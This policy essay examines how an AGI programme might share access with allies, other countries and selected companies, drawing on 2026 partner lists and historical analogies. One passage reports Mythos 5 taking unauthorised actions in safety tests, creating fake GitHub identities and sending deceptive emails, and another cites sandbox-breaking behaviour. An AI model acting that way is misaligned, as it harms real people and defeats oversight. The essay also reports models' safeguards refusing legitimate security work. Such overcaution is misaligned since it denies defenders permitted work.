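A rival government might sabotage an American AGI project before learning how the United States would use its monopoly. If Chinese leaders believed that an American AGI would soon leave them defenceless, they could corrupt a training run through a cyberattack, recruit an insider, cut a data centre's power or, at the extreme, bomb it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such threats could deter every country from racing for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Barnett and Scher analyse a similar scenario, their fourth, in which the threat alone might keep progress slow.

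Critics doubt that a balance in which countries deter each other by threatening to sabotage AGI projects would be stable. Each country would need to know roughly how far its rivals had got and be able to interfere with their work. Security would therefore have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign intelligence services. Training needs a large number of chips, which makes the work easier for rivals to find and damage, but that number may fall.

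The case for government control rests partly on excellent security, but the better the programme hid its progress, the more its rivals would have to guess at it, and a frightened government tends to overestimate. Davidson and Hadshar expect that centralising Western development would prompt China to speed up its own work and try harder to steal the weights. They also mention that China could blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, to slow the Americans down.

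History only partly supports the sabotage theory. Allied saboteurs wrecked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1943 to hold back a German atomic bomb, and the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010. But the Soviet Union did not attack American bomb factories in the 1940s, though it had strong reason to fear the American monopoly. States have mostly sabotaged rivals that could not hit back hard. China could expect severe retaliation for bombing a data centre in Texas, so theft and deniable cyberattacks seem much more likely.

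Who gets access would affect how threatened other countries feel. A government that expected to share in the medicines and economic growth would have less reason to wreck the project than one that expected nothing from it but weapons. Barnett and Scher list benefit-sharing among the things that might help countries move from threats to an agreement. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a special division to prepare for military threats, theft of the weights and a rival's success. That division would have more to offer in a crisis if the programme had not already decided to keep everything for itself.

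## Access for allied governments

A military-led programme that decided to share with allies would still have to choose how much to share. It could send an ally a single software fix, or give it a vote on what to train next. The more it shares, the less the ally depends on the programme, and the less the programme can take back if the two governments fall out.

### Forms of sharing

| Form | What the ally can do | What the supplier can withdraw |
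|---|---|---|
| Finished outputs | Use a result, such as a vaccine design or a list of flaws in its own networks | Future deliveries only |
| Hosted access | Put its own questions to the model, within the supplier's limits | The whole service, within minutes |
| A copy of the weights | Run the model without asking, on its own secrets, and retrain it | Updates, engineers and chips, but not the model |
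| Joint ownership | Help decide what to train, who else gets access and how to divide any profits | Whatever the treaty allows, and in practice whatever is on the supplier's soil |

Sharing only the AGI's finished outputs is the safest choice for the supplier, but the ally doesn't choose what the AGI works on. If the programme searched only American software for flaws, a Danish hospital running Danish software would gain nothing from the fixes.

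Hosted access solves that problem but raises one that most private customers don't have. To have the model check a submarine's software, the French navy would have to send that software to American computers, where the programme could read it. The programme could promise to keep no logs, but logs are its best way to catch misuse.

As a compromise, the United States could run the model on the ally's territory under American guard. It already keeps nuclear bombs at air bases in several European countries on roughly these terms. Allied pilots train to drop the bombs, but American personnel hold them and only the president can authorize their use. For an AGI, this arrangement would protect the weights better than giving the ally a copy, and the ally's data could at least stay in the country.

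*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a joint project that would securely transfer model weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country. These licensees would adapt the model to local needs and host it for domestic users. Belfield compares them to power stations that receive low-enriched uranium from a central plant. Inspectors would check that nobody had copied the weights or trained dangerous abilities into the model, but this would be much harder than accounting for uranium.

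Britain's nuclear submarines carry American Trident missiles, an arrangement close to giving an ally its own copy of an AGI model. Britain can fire the missiles without American permission, but it draws them from a shared stock that the US Navy services in Georgia. If the servicing stopped, Britain would keep a working deterrent for a while and then lose it. A copy of a model would last longer because a file doesn't wear out, though it would fall behind newer models.

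Owning part of a project doesn't automatically give an ally the right to use the model. A treaty could give Japan a board seat and a share of the profits while American law kept the weights secret from every Japanese official. An ally that pays for part of a project should get a written agreement that it can use the model, and make sure Congress has read it. When Congress excluded Britain from nuclear work in 1946, it was largely unaware of what Roosevelt had promised.

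### Two fighter aircraft

The United States has refused allies one advanced weapon and shared another by degrees. Since 1997 Congress has barred sales of the F-22, a stealth fighter, to any foreign government, because members feared its technology would leak. Japan spent years trying to buy it, and Israel and Australia also showed interest. The US Air Force stopped at 187 operational aircraft, far fewer than it had planned, and the production line closed with no foreign orders to keep it open.

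The ban kept the aircraft out of foreign hands, but it couldn't stop thieves from stealing the design from American companies. In 2016 a Chinese businessman pleaded guilty in California to conspiring to steal data on American military aircraft from contractors' computers, and prosecutors said the F-22 was among the targets. Japan, meanwhile, built an experimental stealth aircraft that flew in 2016, and in 2022 it agreed with Britain and Italy to develop a new fighter by 2035. The refusal was one reason, but Japan also wanted to keep its own aircraft industry alive and to upgrade its fighters without asking Washington.

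The United States brought eight countries into the F-35 program to help pay for development. They joined in three tiers, which Belfield says reflected how much each paid, how much technology it received, whether it could bid for subcontracts, and its place in the queue for aircraft. Britain, the only country in the top tier, paid about $2 billion. Italy and the Netherlands were in the second tier, and Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey each paid less than $200 million to join the third. Other allies, including Japan and Israel, later bought the aircraft as customers.

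Even Britain, a top-tier partner in the F-35 programme, did not get full access to the aircraft's software. In 2006 it threatened to pull out unless it got enough of the software to maintain and change the jet independently. It stayed after receiving assurances, but in 2009 the Pentagon said that no partner would get the source code. Partners still depend on the United States for software updates and many spare parts. The Pentagon denied rumours in March 2025 that the F-35 had a hidden "kill switch", but the United States could eventually ground an ally's fleet just by ending its support.

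The United States expelled Turkey, a partner in the F-35 fighter programme, after it took delivery of a Russian air-defence system in 2019, for fear that Russia would learn how to detect the aircraft. Turkey had paid more than $1 billion, and the United States kept its first jets, which were still in the country for pilot training. But Turkish companies made about 900 of the aircraft's parts, so the Pentagon had to spend several years and hundreds of millions of dollars finding replacements.

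Belfield considers the F-35 a better template for an allied AI project than international science projects such as the CERN physics laboratory, whose work has little military use. The F-35 is a good template for deciding what each partner gets, but a weaker one for keeping control afterwards. An AGI programme that gave its partners the weights would have less control over them than the F-35's makers have over its users, because chips are the only American parts the partners would need to keep running the model. To have the same control, the programme would have to keep the weights and offer hosted access.

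### Ukraine's satellite images

In March 2025 the United States showed how quickly it could cut off a partner that relied on a hosted service. Ukraine's officers used an American government website that offers commercial satellite images, many of them taken by Maxar, a private company. After President Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office on February 28, the United States paused arms deliveries and then intelligence sharing. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts on the website, as Maxar confirmed on March 7. The government paid for the subscription, so it decided who could log in.

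The Trump administration paused its help because it wanted Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, not because Ukraine had misused the pictures. Trump's envoy, Keith Kellogg, likened the pause to hitting a mule on the nose to get its attention. On March 11 Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed the same day to resume its help.

The suspension lasted only about a week, and Ukraine had other sources, including European satellite companies and French intelligence. An ally that relied on the only AGI might have no substitute. Its government would have to assume that the supplier could use access as leverage in an unrelated dispute over trade or troops. It would therefore be sensible for the ally to run its power grid and air defences on a weaker model that it controlled, and to use the AGI only for work that could stop for a month. This would also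 reduce the influence the supplier gained by sharing.

### What allies received in 2026

No ally has received a military AGI, so the closest evidence comes from private frontier models, where access depends on both the company and the White House. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had to wait months for Anthropic's Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed access in late May, after EU lobbying, and that the two sides then argued for months about the type and scope of that access.

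The June 12 order against foreign users complicated the talks. When the government lifted it, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to some American organisations and was still discussing access for its international partners with officials. On September 10 the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier.

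Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos in April. But it didn't get Mythos 5.1 either, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left it out of testing before a release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. British officials worried about a wider turn to protectionism among American technology companies.

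In late September, the White House then made a broader request, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico broke the story and a British official confirmed it, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

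That is hard to reconcile with AISI's own experience, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only weeks earlier. American officials may have already finished with Astra, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. Either way, Britain went from testing models through its relationships with companies to waiting for another government to go first.

The official also said that the government wanted to protect American systems before partners got the models. That makes sense for software that only Americans use, but British and American hospitals run many of the same programs, so British defenders also have to wait to start looking for flaws in them. AISI also finds faults in the models themselves. It had recently reported unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5 when the model worked as an agent, and a supplier that excludes such a tester loses these warnings.

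The exclusion didn't last. In October, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), security teams could apply for Mythos 5.1 through three tiers of access. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Britain had missed one version of Mythos. For a close ally, the restrictions of 2026 meant delayed access, though it didn't know at the time how long the delay would last.

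OpenAI has shared its cyber models with allies more widely. It says it has given access to ENISA and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and that it supplies NATO's communications agency, which has used up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) a month. Poland's emergency response team used the models to help find six flaws in widely used router software. The manufacturer released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that they would stop attacks it had already seen. A separate review used models from OpenAI and others to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them.

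Those results come from a supplier advertising its product, but they include fixes that outsiders can inspect, so the benefit to allies seems real. Ukraine's digital ministry is also using OpenAI's tools to protect civilian infrastructure. Less than two years after losing its satellite pictures, Ukraine again depends on a service that the American government can interrupt.

In June, The National asked the State Department whether the new restrictions on models contradicted Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI. A representative replied that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". Some allies have meanwhile been working more closely with each other. AISI agreed in May to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on managing the risks of advanced AI. Such agreements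 help allies evaluate models but don't give them access to any.

### Proposals that give other countries a stake

Several writers propose making other countries part-owners from the start to avoid this dependence. They disagree about whether governments or investors should own the project, and they say much more about who pays and votes than about who may use the model.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. They would pool money to build computing clusters on American soil, where American security agencies would guard them. The partners would first train one pilot model on chips they had ordered a generation in advance. If that went well, they would expand the partnership and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. China would be excluded, because Belfield considers a joint project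 with it "neither feasible nor desirable".

He gives the United States three reasons to share. Allies would pay part of a cost that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. They also have resources the project needs, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese factories, British and Canadian researchers, and plentiful energy in Canada, France and Scandinavia. Finally, a president would find it harder to plan a surprise attack in secret if several governments and companies had to know about it, so rivals might be less frightened. The cost argument has weakened since 2024 because private companies have kept raising the money, but the chip argument is still strong.

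Belfield ranks his proposed partnership against a national project and a private one on seven desirable properties. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. The misuse ranking depends on the partners being able to restrain the United States. But he expects the American government to make the final decisions and to notify or consult its partners, whose remaining power would be to leave.

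Allies' bargaining power would shrink as the project advanced. Before the first training run, the Netherlands could refuse to supply chipmaking machines. Once the cluster was running in Texas, the Dutch could withhold new machines but couldn't take back those already in use, and if they left the project, they wouldn't get the model. Allies would have to settle their terms of access at the beginning, when the United States needed them most.

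*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes an organisation that gave allies a formal vote. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States could have built one alone, but it chose to work with partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, influence in developing countries and a system that the telephone company AT&T didn't monopolise. It also needed other countries' consent for ground stations.

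Votes depended on how much each country used the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at first and never less than 50.5% under the early rules. For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

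Intelsat succeeded, covering every inhabited continent by 1969, and the Soviet rival that followed remained small. In return for favourable initial terms, the United States promised to renegotiate later, and the permanent agreements of 1973 capped the US vote at 40% and took management away from the American company that had run the system. A president who knew that history might refuse to make the same promise about AGI. An ally might not believe the promise anyway, since a country with the only AGI would be under little pressure to give up control later.

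The members also received free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, which Forethought counts among the main benefits for the Europeans. An AGI consortium could hardly offer the same access, because training methods would let a member, or a spy in one of its ministries, build a separate model. A reader of the online forum version of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* similarly objected that it would be hard, if not impossible, for a multilateral project to stop the technology from spreading. Without the technical data, allies would still benefit from a service and a vote, but they would get less than they did in 1964.

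Military uses also make Intelsat's approach harder to apply to AGI. Armed forces built their own satellites, so Intelsat's members could share the civilian system without sharing the military one. Forethought acknowledges that AGI has more important military uses than communications satellites do. If an Intelsat for AGI shared one general model, it would have to decide whether a member could use it for targeting or code-breaking, a question that the original Intelsat largely avoided.

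MacAskill later set out a fuller plan based on Intelsat. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that most of the gains would come from a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Those aims conflict because a monopoly has no competitors, and Hadshar and Davidson argued about a single Western project that competitors are a check leaders can't easily remove. Votes for foreign governments might replace some of that check, but only if the host country honoured them.

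*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes relying on share ownership instead of a new treaty body. One or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments almost anywhere could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares would carry far more votes than others, and buyers of those might have to be citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign owners to sell. Bostrom offers this alternative to a military-led programme partly as a reason not to start one.

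He thinks that property law is more dependable than a newly invented institution, that foreign shareholders would have less reason to sabotage a company they partly owned, and that something close to his model already exists. He also argues that his model would be fairer than an American national project, which would leave out 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two on the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone owns the same amount and 1 means that one person owns everything. He estimates global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92 and a project belonging equally to all Americans at 0.96. These estimates support his claim that shareholding is fairer, but it is still a low standard of fairness because the richest own nearly everything.

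Bostrom himself raises the main objection on access, which is that the host government might restrict sales of the best models abroad, and even to its own citizens. Shareholders affected by the restrictions would still receive dividends but could not use the product. A foreign investor in Anthropic would have been in that position on June 12, when the order took away access to the model.

Bostrom suggests protections such as placing data centres in several countries, or designing them to stop unless enough foreign governments keep sending a coded signal. These measures would give other countries real power over the host. No defence department would willingly accept them, because a few foreign governments could then switch off its most important system during a war.

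### Leaks against rival projects

An American official who opposes sharing can cite Klaus Fuchs, the spy who came to Los Alamos with the British team. Belfield takes this objection seriously but notes that several of the other atomic spies were American. The United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies, and he would keep the clusters in America under American guard. That would address the theft of weights from allied buildings, but allied staff who work on the project would still learn how to train the model.

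The risk of sharing AGI with an ally depends heavily on how it is shared. Each copy of the weights in another country gives spies another building and workforce to target. Hosted access for a few hundred vetted analysts adds much less risk, and if the public can already use a version of the same model, refusing those analysts would protect very little.

If the United States denies its allies access to AGI, they may build their own. Belfield sketches a project without the United States that would combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and European money. He cites a report that the European Commission was considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. But he calls such a project very much a second-best option for the allies, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence against China and would hesitate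 to join a project it opposed.

The history of rockets suggests that allies denied a technology can still build their own, slowly. In the early 1970s France and West Germany built two communications satellites called Symphonie but had no rocket to launch them. The United States agreed to launch them only if they stayed experimental, largely to protect the American-led Intelsat from a commercial competitor. The French concluded that Europe needed its own launcher. Ariane first flew in December 1979, and by the late 1980s it was carrying roughly half of the world's commercial satellites. The restriction protected Intelsat for a few years, but it also helped create a lasting competitor to the American launch industry.

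An AGI built by allies might arrive too late to matter if the American lead grew quickly, and allies know this. They could hurt the American programme sooner without training a model of their own. The Dutch government could stop helping to keep advanced chipmaking machines out of China, or European ministries could adopt Chinese open-weight models.

Sharing access wouldn't remove an ally's motive to build its own model. France developed its own bomb while it belonged to NATO, and Intelsat's members later launched their own regional satellites. Bostrom expects that a rival power might run its own AGI project even if it owned many shares in an American one. But access makes an ally's own project less urgent, which may be enough if the programme's aim is to preserve a lead of a year or two.

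On balance, there is a strong case for giving close allies hosted access, but only a weak one for giving them the weights, unless an ally supplies something the programme can't replace. The terms would matter as much as the access. After what happened to Ukraine and AISI, an ally would want a promise of several months' notice before any cut-off and a place in the queue that didn't change with each new version. The United States would give up some leverage by agreeing, but an ally that trusted the service would have less reason to pay for a substitute.

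### Countries outside every alliance

Most people live in countries that would not be counted as close allies, such as India, Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil. Their governments have little to bargain with, so most would get only finished outputs, such as medicines, and whatever the programme offered the public. The June 12 order is a discouraging precedent even for public access, because it also covered Anthropic's public model.

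Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would inspect AI development and help share its benefits. States without an approved system of regulation would lose the right to import advanced chips. A country such as Brazil would accept inspections in return for access to those chips and a share of the benefits, much as countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections of their reactors.

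Under Bostrom's model, a poor country could buy shares, but he concedes that each of its people would have very little influence. He suggests that charities, religious organisations or state funds could hold shares for those who can't afford them. He also points out that the same people would probably have even less say over an American military project, but that doesn't give them any access.

Intelsat served poorer countries better than either plan promises to, partly because it had to charge every country the same rate for the same service. When competition forced prices down in rich countries, they also fell in poor ones, where they would otherwise have been much higher. Forethought lists this among the reasons that rich countries eventually lost interest and let Intelsat go private in 2001. A similar rule for hosted access to an AGI would be simple to write, but rich members would have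 the same reason to abandon it.

The United States accepted such terms in the 1960s because it was competing with the Soviet Union for the goodwill of developing countries. It has a similar reason now, but faces stronger competition. The Soviet satellite system never attracted many users, while a ministry in Jakarta can already download a capable Chinese model for free and run it without anyone's permission. To win over that ministry, an American programme would have to offer a clearly better model that the ministry could expect to keep.

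## Access for selected companies

A government programme would have to give some companies access to the model even if officials wanted to keep it to themselves. Private companies run most of the power stations, banks, hospitals and telephone networks in the United States, and an enemy with a comparable model might attack those before it attacked an army base. An attack on power stations would also harm the base, which probably buys its electricity from a local utility.

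Contractors would have access from the start. A cloud company can't keep a model running without handling it, and a chip designer can't easily build processors for a model it knows nothing about. Other companies would become involved once the programme had something to manufacture. The army couldn't make a new drug for 300 million people, so it would need a pharmaceutical company, whose chemists would have questions about the design.

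These companies need different things. A utility could manage with hosted access, or even with a list of the flaws in its control software. The drug company needs one output and some follow-up answers. Only the contractor that hosts the model needs the weights on its machines, and few of its technicians need to be able to copy them. Giving all these "trusted partners" the same access would give most of them more than they need.

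### The partner lists of 2026

The best evidence about how companies are selected comes from private models with advanced cyberattack abilities. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave its unreleased Mythos Preview to 11 outside organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the aim was to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had an equally good model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

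By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. It chose organisations where a software breach would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

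The government began choosing some of the companies that month, when the Commerce Department eased its export order and approved a list of American organisations for Mythos 5. An unnamed source cited by The Indian Express put the number at more than 100, including many Fortune 500 companies and many Glasswing members. Foreign employees of an approved company could use the model without an export licence, while companies not on the list were still subject to the licensing rules. Two foreign engineers with the same nationality and the same job could therefore have different legal rights to use Mythos, depending on whether their employer was approved.

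| List | Date (2026) | Size | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | April 7 | 11 named partners and over 40 others | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | April 14 | Thousands of people and hundreds of teams | OpenAI, from applicants who proved their identity |
| Glasswing expansion | June 2 | About 150 more | Anthropic, after talks with the government and others |
| Mythos 5 | June 26 | More than 100 | The Commerce Department approved the list |
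| GPT-5.6 preview | June 26 | About 20 | OpenAI, with government approval |

The GPT-5.6 list was the shortest and most secret. OpenAI named none of the customers when it announced the preview, according to the Los Angeles Times. But the list limited access for only 13 days, until general release.

Outsiders complained that they could not tell how companies qualified. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, said of the Mythos list, "No one knows how these companies are picked and why everyone else is excluded." According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based". The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* later reported that membership may be among the most sought-after in corporate America, and that companies outside the administration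 were still confused about the programme.

### From nomination to audit

Someone must propose a company before it can be approved. Anthropic invited its Glasswing partners, whereas a military-led programme would probably start from the Pentagon's existing rules for classified contracts. Under those rules, a company can't apply for its own security clearance. A government agency or a contractor that already has clearance must sponsor it and show that the work requires access to classified information. This stops companies from seeking clearances just to advertise them, but it favours those that already work for the Pentagon. A start-up with a better way to protect hospital networks would first have to find a sponsor.

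Open application avoids that problem. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is the most detailed public procedure of this kind, and since October it has let companies apply for one of three tiers:

- Defense Access is for ordinary security work, such as analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack computer systems with the owner's permission in order to test them. Up to 75 people per organisation can use it, and the target for a decision is two weeks.
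- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Up to 25 people can use it, and Anthropic reviews every application with the US government, with no target date.

Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier.

It is less clear who has the final say. Executive Order 14409 tells developers and the government to choose trusted partners together, but Just Security points out that the order never defines the term. The order also doesn't cover what happens if the two disagree. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* describes a government programme called Gold Eagle as close to a mandatory checkpoint for partner lists, though the White House insists that taking part is optional. After the June 12 export order, some Glasswing members kept the older Mythos Preview, while the EU's ENISA learned that its invitation was no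 longer valid. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* infers from this that Anthropic was deciding case by case.

If the model belonged to the government, the defence department could approve partners alone, with no company to disagree. It would choose better with help from other departments. The Treasury knows which small payment companies the banking system depends on, and the Department of Energy knows which substations matter, whereas military staff would tend to think of the contractors they already meet.

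Approval also has to come with limits on use. By default, Anthropic's partners may use the model only on their own code, products and infrastructure. A security company that wants to use it for clients needs separate approval, and its staff must usually review the results before a client sees them. OpenAI allows more in its Daybreak programme for cyber defenders. According to it-daily, Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks can build OpenAI's models into security products and services they sell. Resale brings some of the benefit to small customers who would never be approved themselves, but it also gives the approved sellers a product that other sellers can't match.

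The model's owner does most of the auditing. Anthropic generally requires partners to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and OpenAI requires continuous monitoring. Some security conditions rely on self-reporting, as applicants for Anthropic's programme "attest" that they have the required controls. The Pentagon goes further by sending inspectors to the buildings of contractors that hold secrets. A military-led programme could combine monitoring with inspections by automatically logging partners' queries and occasionally visiting to check who is using the model.

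Vetting the people who use a model may not be enough when the model acts by itself. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Britain's AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests in July, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The model created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had switched off key safeguards for the tests, but trusted partners also get versions with fewer safeguards. Even a partner with honest staff could do the same harm by accident, so auditors would have to check what the model did as well as what people asked it to do.

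Audits of partner companies do not cover how the companies were chosen, and no outside body is responsible for reviewing those choices for the 2026 lists. An inspector general could do this for a military programme by comparing accepted and rejected applications, even if both had to stay secret.

### The case for a short list

Giving a few companies access to the model can protect people far beyond those companies, because most organisations run software from the same few suppliers. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a village clinic gets the fix in an ordinary update and doesn't need the model itself. If Anthropic's estimate of 100 million people per attack is anywhere near right, 200 well-chosen organisations could cover much of the world's important software.

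More partners might not fix flaws any faster. Anthropic found that checking, reporting and patching flaws was now slower than discovering them. If the volunteers who maintain a free program already have hundreds of reports to read, another thousand companies scanning it would mostly send them duplicates. The executive order in the Federal Register directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with the NSA and others, to coordinate the scanning and distribute the fixes. It could coordinate 200 organisations much more easily than 200,000.

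Each company given access adds accounts that a thief could steal. A small group is easier to watch, and restricting access to it gives defenders a head start until attackers get a comparable model.

This is a good argument for restricting a hacking tool for a few months, but it applies poorly to most of what an AGI could do. A software fix reaches everyone through an update, usually for free. If six pharmaceutical companies had sole use of an AGI, they would decide which diseases it worked on and what the drugs cost. Even in cybersecurity, some flaws affect only one user. A county water utility may run a control system that a local contractor set up years ago, and no large supplier will ever look at it.

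### Winners and those left out

Whoever selects the companies for early access gives them a commercial advantage. JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named launch partners, though a few months of better security probably didn't win it many customers from other banks. Early access to an AGI could be a much larger advantage, because the AGI could do most of the work of a company's professional staff. A chemical company with six months' sole use could patent hundreds of processes that its competitors would soon have discovered, and hold those patents for up to 20 years, long after the restriction had ended.

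OpenAI's Sam Altman supports extensive safety testing but wrote in June, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." In April, OpenAI had objected more broadly in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), rejecting the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promising objective criteria, such as identity checks, instead. OpenAI earns more when it has more customers, so it would be likely to take this view. Its programme was also less open than it sounds. Most members got ordinary models with fewer refusals, and only the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, the version OpenAI had trained for security work.

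Favouritism could be political as well as commercial. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes hypothetical cases of both. In one, the administration secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic counterpart. In another, a president holds back one developer's model while approving that of a competitor in which his family has invested. The think tank is a longstanding opponent of Trump's, but such cases would be possible under any president who could keep the list of partners and the reasons for decisions secret. A military programme would have better legal grounds for secrecy than the White House has now.

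The unpublished framework may also help the largest AI developers. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nolan reports that some small developers fear exempting open models will push customers towards closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Others think the exemption helps challengers by sparing them a review. Officials explained the framework to only a handful of companies, and most small developers were not among them.

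Small defenders have the most straightforward complaint. Anthropic itself wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. At the time, Glasswing had room for about 200. Public models are a poor substitute because their safeguards often block legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

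Joining can also be burdensome. Law firm Wilson Sonsini warns, in WSGR Data Advisor's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, that trusted partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep working with the government. This is harder for a rural hospital, which may have one person handling both security and IT support, than for a large bank with lawyers and a security department.

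### Criteria, appeals, expiry dates and equal terms

A supplier can publish its access criteria without helping attackers much, as Anthropic does for its verification programme. A small testing firm with none of the usual accreditations can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Attackers can read that list and try to fake the evidence, but inventing a year of business history takes effort, and Anthropic checks public registries. A military programme could publish at least this much and keep its intelligence checks on each applicant secret.

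Applicants rejected by Anthropic may reapply after seven days, but its published procedure includes no appeal to anyone outside the company. That is tolerable while they can go to OpenAI instead. If one programme held the only AGI, a company it wrongly refused would have no alternative. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model, and the same rule could cover a company's exclusion from a partner list.

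Secrecy makes appeals harder but not impossible. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who had lost his clearance and his job because of statements by people he never had a chance to question. The following year, President Eisenhower set up hearings for contractors' employees. A rejected company could similarly get a summary of the reasons, a chance to answer them, and a decision from someone who hadn't drawn up the list of selected companies.

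An expiry date on the list of selected companies would limit the damage from bad choices, but the executive order doesn't set one. The GPT-5.6 preview was short enough that companies left off the list lost little, but nobody had guaranteed that it would be short. If the law ended a list automatically after, say, 90 days, officials who wanted to extend it would have to explain why. Without such a rule, the excluded companies would have to argue for ending the list, probably against partners that benefit from it.

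Partners also need some protection against suddenly losing access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the technology and security industries after Anthropic switched off its models on June 12. A notice period would have helped, except where the model itself was causing harm.

Under equal terms, every approved company pays the same price and gets the same version on the same day. Anthropic set one price for Glasswing members after their free credits ran out. For manufacturing, a programme could go further and license each design to any company that met the safety standards, much as Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to issue only nonexclusive licences. No single company would then own the result, but the programme might have to pay for clinical trials that a company with a monopoly would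 have funded.

### Bell's transistor and the 1956 decree

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T, built the first transistor in December 1947. It showed the device to the armed forces shortly before announcing it in mid-1948, and they chose not to classify it. The army then paid for much of the early development, so the transistor is a fair example of a private owner widely sharing a technology of heavy military interest.

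Bell shared the transistor in stages. In September 1951 it held a symposium, mostly for the armed services and their contractors, on what transistors could do. Companies that wanted to learn how to make them had to buy a licence from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm. The licence required a $25,000 advance against royalties, roughly $300,000 in today's money. In April 1952 more than 100 people from 40 licensed companies, some of them foreign, spent over a week learning the methods and visiting a factory in Pennsylvania. Bell printed the lectures in volumes that engineers nicknamed "Mother Bell's Cookbook".

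This was still selected access, but the main test was whether a company could pay. Texas Instruments, then known mainly for equipment to search for oil, qualified by paying. One of its executives later recalled that people at Bell had been amused by its ambition to compete. Two years after the symposium, the company was selling silicon transistors, ahead of much larger companies. A committee choosing the most important electronics firms in 1952 would probably have left it out.

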